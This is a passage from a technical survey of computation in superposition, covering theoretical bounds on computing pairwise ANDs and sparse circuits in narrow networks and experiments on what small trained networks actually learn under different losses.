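For pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit usually assign a random set of neurons to each output, and both of the output's inputs write to that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only if both inputs are on. This works if no input is used in more than about the fourth root of m′ outputs, where m′ is the total number of outputs. For a million outputs, the limit is about 31. They give each input above the limit its own random set, as Hänni and colleagues do, and treat pairs of one common and one rare input separately.

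The main proofs assume that at most two features are active. Adler and Shavit extend them to v active features, but the width then grows by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. For ten active features, $v2^v$ is 10,240, so their upper and lower bounds nearly match only for very sparse inputs. Some sparsity assumption is probably unavoidable because, as Adler and Shavit point out, a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs for all inputs with many fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

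Hänni and colleagues use separate error-correction layers, which let a network of width d carry out sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$ over many layers. For d = 4,096, this is about 262,000 features per layer, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They also show that when the margin is tiny, a cutoff may be able to detect each of two features even though no MLP layer would let a cutoff detect their AND.

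### Small networks inside a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel proposed a more general construction in 2024. They replaced the logic gates with many small networks, or circuits, that share the neurons of a large one. They miscalculated the errors in networks with several layers, and the errors in fact grew too quickly. The follow-up post *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* corrects the calculation and changes the construction.

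Suppose a network of width d contains T circuits, each with c neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active on any input. Each active circuit leaks a little into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The weights of inactive circuits are still in the network, and they process this leakage and send it back to the active circuits in the next layer. If nothing stopped this, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tc/d}$ per layer, or about ten when the circuits have 100 times as many neurons per layer in total as the network.

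The corrected construction limits the leakage in several ways:

- It copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons and reads it back by averaging the copies.
- No two circuit neurons share more than one network neuron, so one circuit can affect only one of another's copies.
- Circuits share neurons with different circuits in each layer, so the same errors do not keep meeting.
- The inactive circuits must ignore small inputs. Network neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay at zero and send nothing back.

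The resulting limit on the number of circuits, apart from constants and logarithms, is

$$T\approx\frac{d^2}{k^2c^2}.$$

A network of width 4,096 could hold about 10,500 circuits of four neurons per layer if ten are active at once. A circuit with c neurons per layer has c² weights per layer, so with k circuits active at once, all the circuits together can have only about 1/k² as many parameters as the network, or 1% in this example. This fraction applies when every circuit must work on every input, and it rises to about 1/k if only the average error has to be small.

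This limit comes from analysing one construction, so it doesn't rule out others that hold more circuits. But it grows quadratically with width, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's count.

### Thresholds far below the square-root bound

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller widths for a task that looks similar. They gave each of m yes-or-no features a random Gaussian direction in d dimensions, made k randomly chosen features active, and asked how large d must be to read the AND of every pair. The unit for each pair adds the linear readings of its two features and compares the sum with a cutoff. The sum is about 2 if both features are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is.

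The answer depends on the cutoff and on the standard of success:

| Standard of success | Cutoff | Width for very small k | Width for 10 active out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 3/2 | 16 k ln m | 2,579 |
| All outputs correct with high probability | 3/2 | 8 k ln m | 2,192 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | Best choice | 4 k ln m | 1,518 |
| All outputs correct with high probability | Best choice | 2 k ln m | 1,368 |

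The simple constants hold only when log k is negligible compared with log m. The last column uses the paper's more complete formulas, which are still approximations for large k and m. With ten active features, the widths from these formulas differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the simple constants differ by a factor of eight.

The constants come from pairs with exactly one active feature. There are about km of these pairs, and the interference in each sum has variance about 2k/d. With the cutoff at 3/2, an error requires interference of at least 1/2, so for small k the expected number of errors is roughly $m\,e^{-d/(16k)}$, which becomes small once d exceeds 16k ln m.

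Getting every output right usually takes only half that width. Only k features are active, so their readings are probably all close to 1. An error then has to come from an inactive feature, whose reading has a variance of only k/d. The largest of about m such readings is roughly $\sqrt{2k\ln m/d}$, which is below 1/2 once d exceeds 8k ln m. The expected number of errors is larger because, in rare cases, one active feature's reading is badly wrong and makes many pairs wrong at once.

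Moving the cutoff towards 2 allows almost twice as much interference, which divides both widths by four. Pairs whose features are both active then have a smaller margin, but there are few such pairs when k is small.

These widths are all far below Adler and Shavit's bound for the same number of outputs. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. An architecture that could compute that many ANDs in any specified order would need a width of 1.5 million if its 8-bit weights filled one square layer. The two results do not conflict, because they count different parts of the network.

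Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector and give every AND its own readout unit. At a width of 1,368, the 500 billion readout units have about $6.8\times10^{14}$ weights, almost 300 times the number of 8-bit parameters that Adler and Shavit's bound requires. The outputs also stay in separate units and don't have to fit back into a narrow layer. The thresholds show what a later unit could compute from a stored vector, but a real layer has only enough units for a tiny fraction of the pairs.

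### What trained networks learn

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues published a case in which training seemed to find them. Their 50-neuron network learned to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, which took values between −1 and 1.

The natural baseline computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

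Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network represented its inputs by random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them to the output. Random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the connection added a little of every input to every output. Training the network was therefore equivalent to training a plain 50-neuron layer on the labels

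$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by approximating this linear mixing, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

Several experiments supported this explanation. Without the mixing matrix, the network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the matrix returned to the baseline's loss as soon as the researchers fine-tuned it on clean labels. Larger random matrices increased the network's advantage, up to a point. The neurons also read and wrote mostly in about 50 directions, the leading directions of the mixing. A network that the researchers built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline but did not match the trained network, so they did not fully explain the learned solution.

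A different loss does lead to shared computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained the 50 neurons on the average fourth power of the error. One error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of size 0.1 under squared error, but as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. Ignoring half the functions therefore raises the loss much more than a little interference everywhere.

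With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignored half of them. The other exponents above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The network assigned each input a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. The encoder weights were about 0.34 for neurons in an input's set and slightly negative for the others. To test whether the sets identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto another input's neurons. The strongest output was always the one belonging to the new set. Given the sets, weights described by three numbers achieved a loss within 13% of the trained network's. The outputs were systematically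 too small, with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which reduced interference with inactive functions.

This network is good evidence that training can find a shared code of the kind Hänni and colleagues proposed, but the result depends on how training measures error. Training on squared error did not produce the shared code, which suggests that the code does no better by that measure. Borobia and colleagues saw a similar contrast in 400 small networks they trained. With squared error, some features could not be detected by any cutoff on a linear reading, even when active alone. With the fourth power of the error, the features they tested stayed detectable with up to four active at once at the smallest width, and up to ten at a width of 400.

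Language models train on a loss that compares probability distributions, rather than on either of these losses. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) used a loss of that type to train a small network whose vocabulary was much larger than its width. Given a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens, the network had to assign those tokens equal probability and all others almost none.

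The trained network behaved like a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by switching on several positions for each member. An item counts as a member if all its positions are on, so the filter never misses a member but sometimes accepts an item whose positions were switched on by other members. The network gave each token a sparse set of positions, and its neurons turned the weighted sum into a nearly uniform signal on the positions in use. In Gibson's examples, when the network wrongly gave probability to another token, the input tokens' positions included all or nearly all of that token's positions.

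A Bloom filter needs little width. By the standard analysis, it can store a set of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 in about 336 positions, with a 1% chance that at least one other token is falsely counted as a member. Gibson did not fully explain the trained weights and states that there is no evidence that language models use this method.

Training does not always find sparse codes. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network that learned to compute all pairwise ANDs with a dense circuit, in which every neuron helps compute every output. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also reports dense circuits for this task. It uses the term "compressed computation" for coping with a shortage of neurons and parameters, and distinguishes this from computation in superposition. A network can face either problem without the other. For example, 50 neurons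 may have to compute 100 functions even though each input and output has its own coordinate.

The 100-ReLU networks and Gibson's networks have only one hidden layer. In the corrected circuit construction, leakage from inactive circuits does not return to the active circuits until the second layer, so these networks never had to learn to suppress it.
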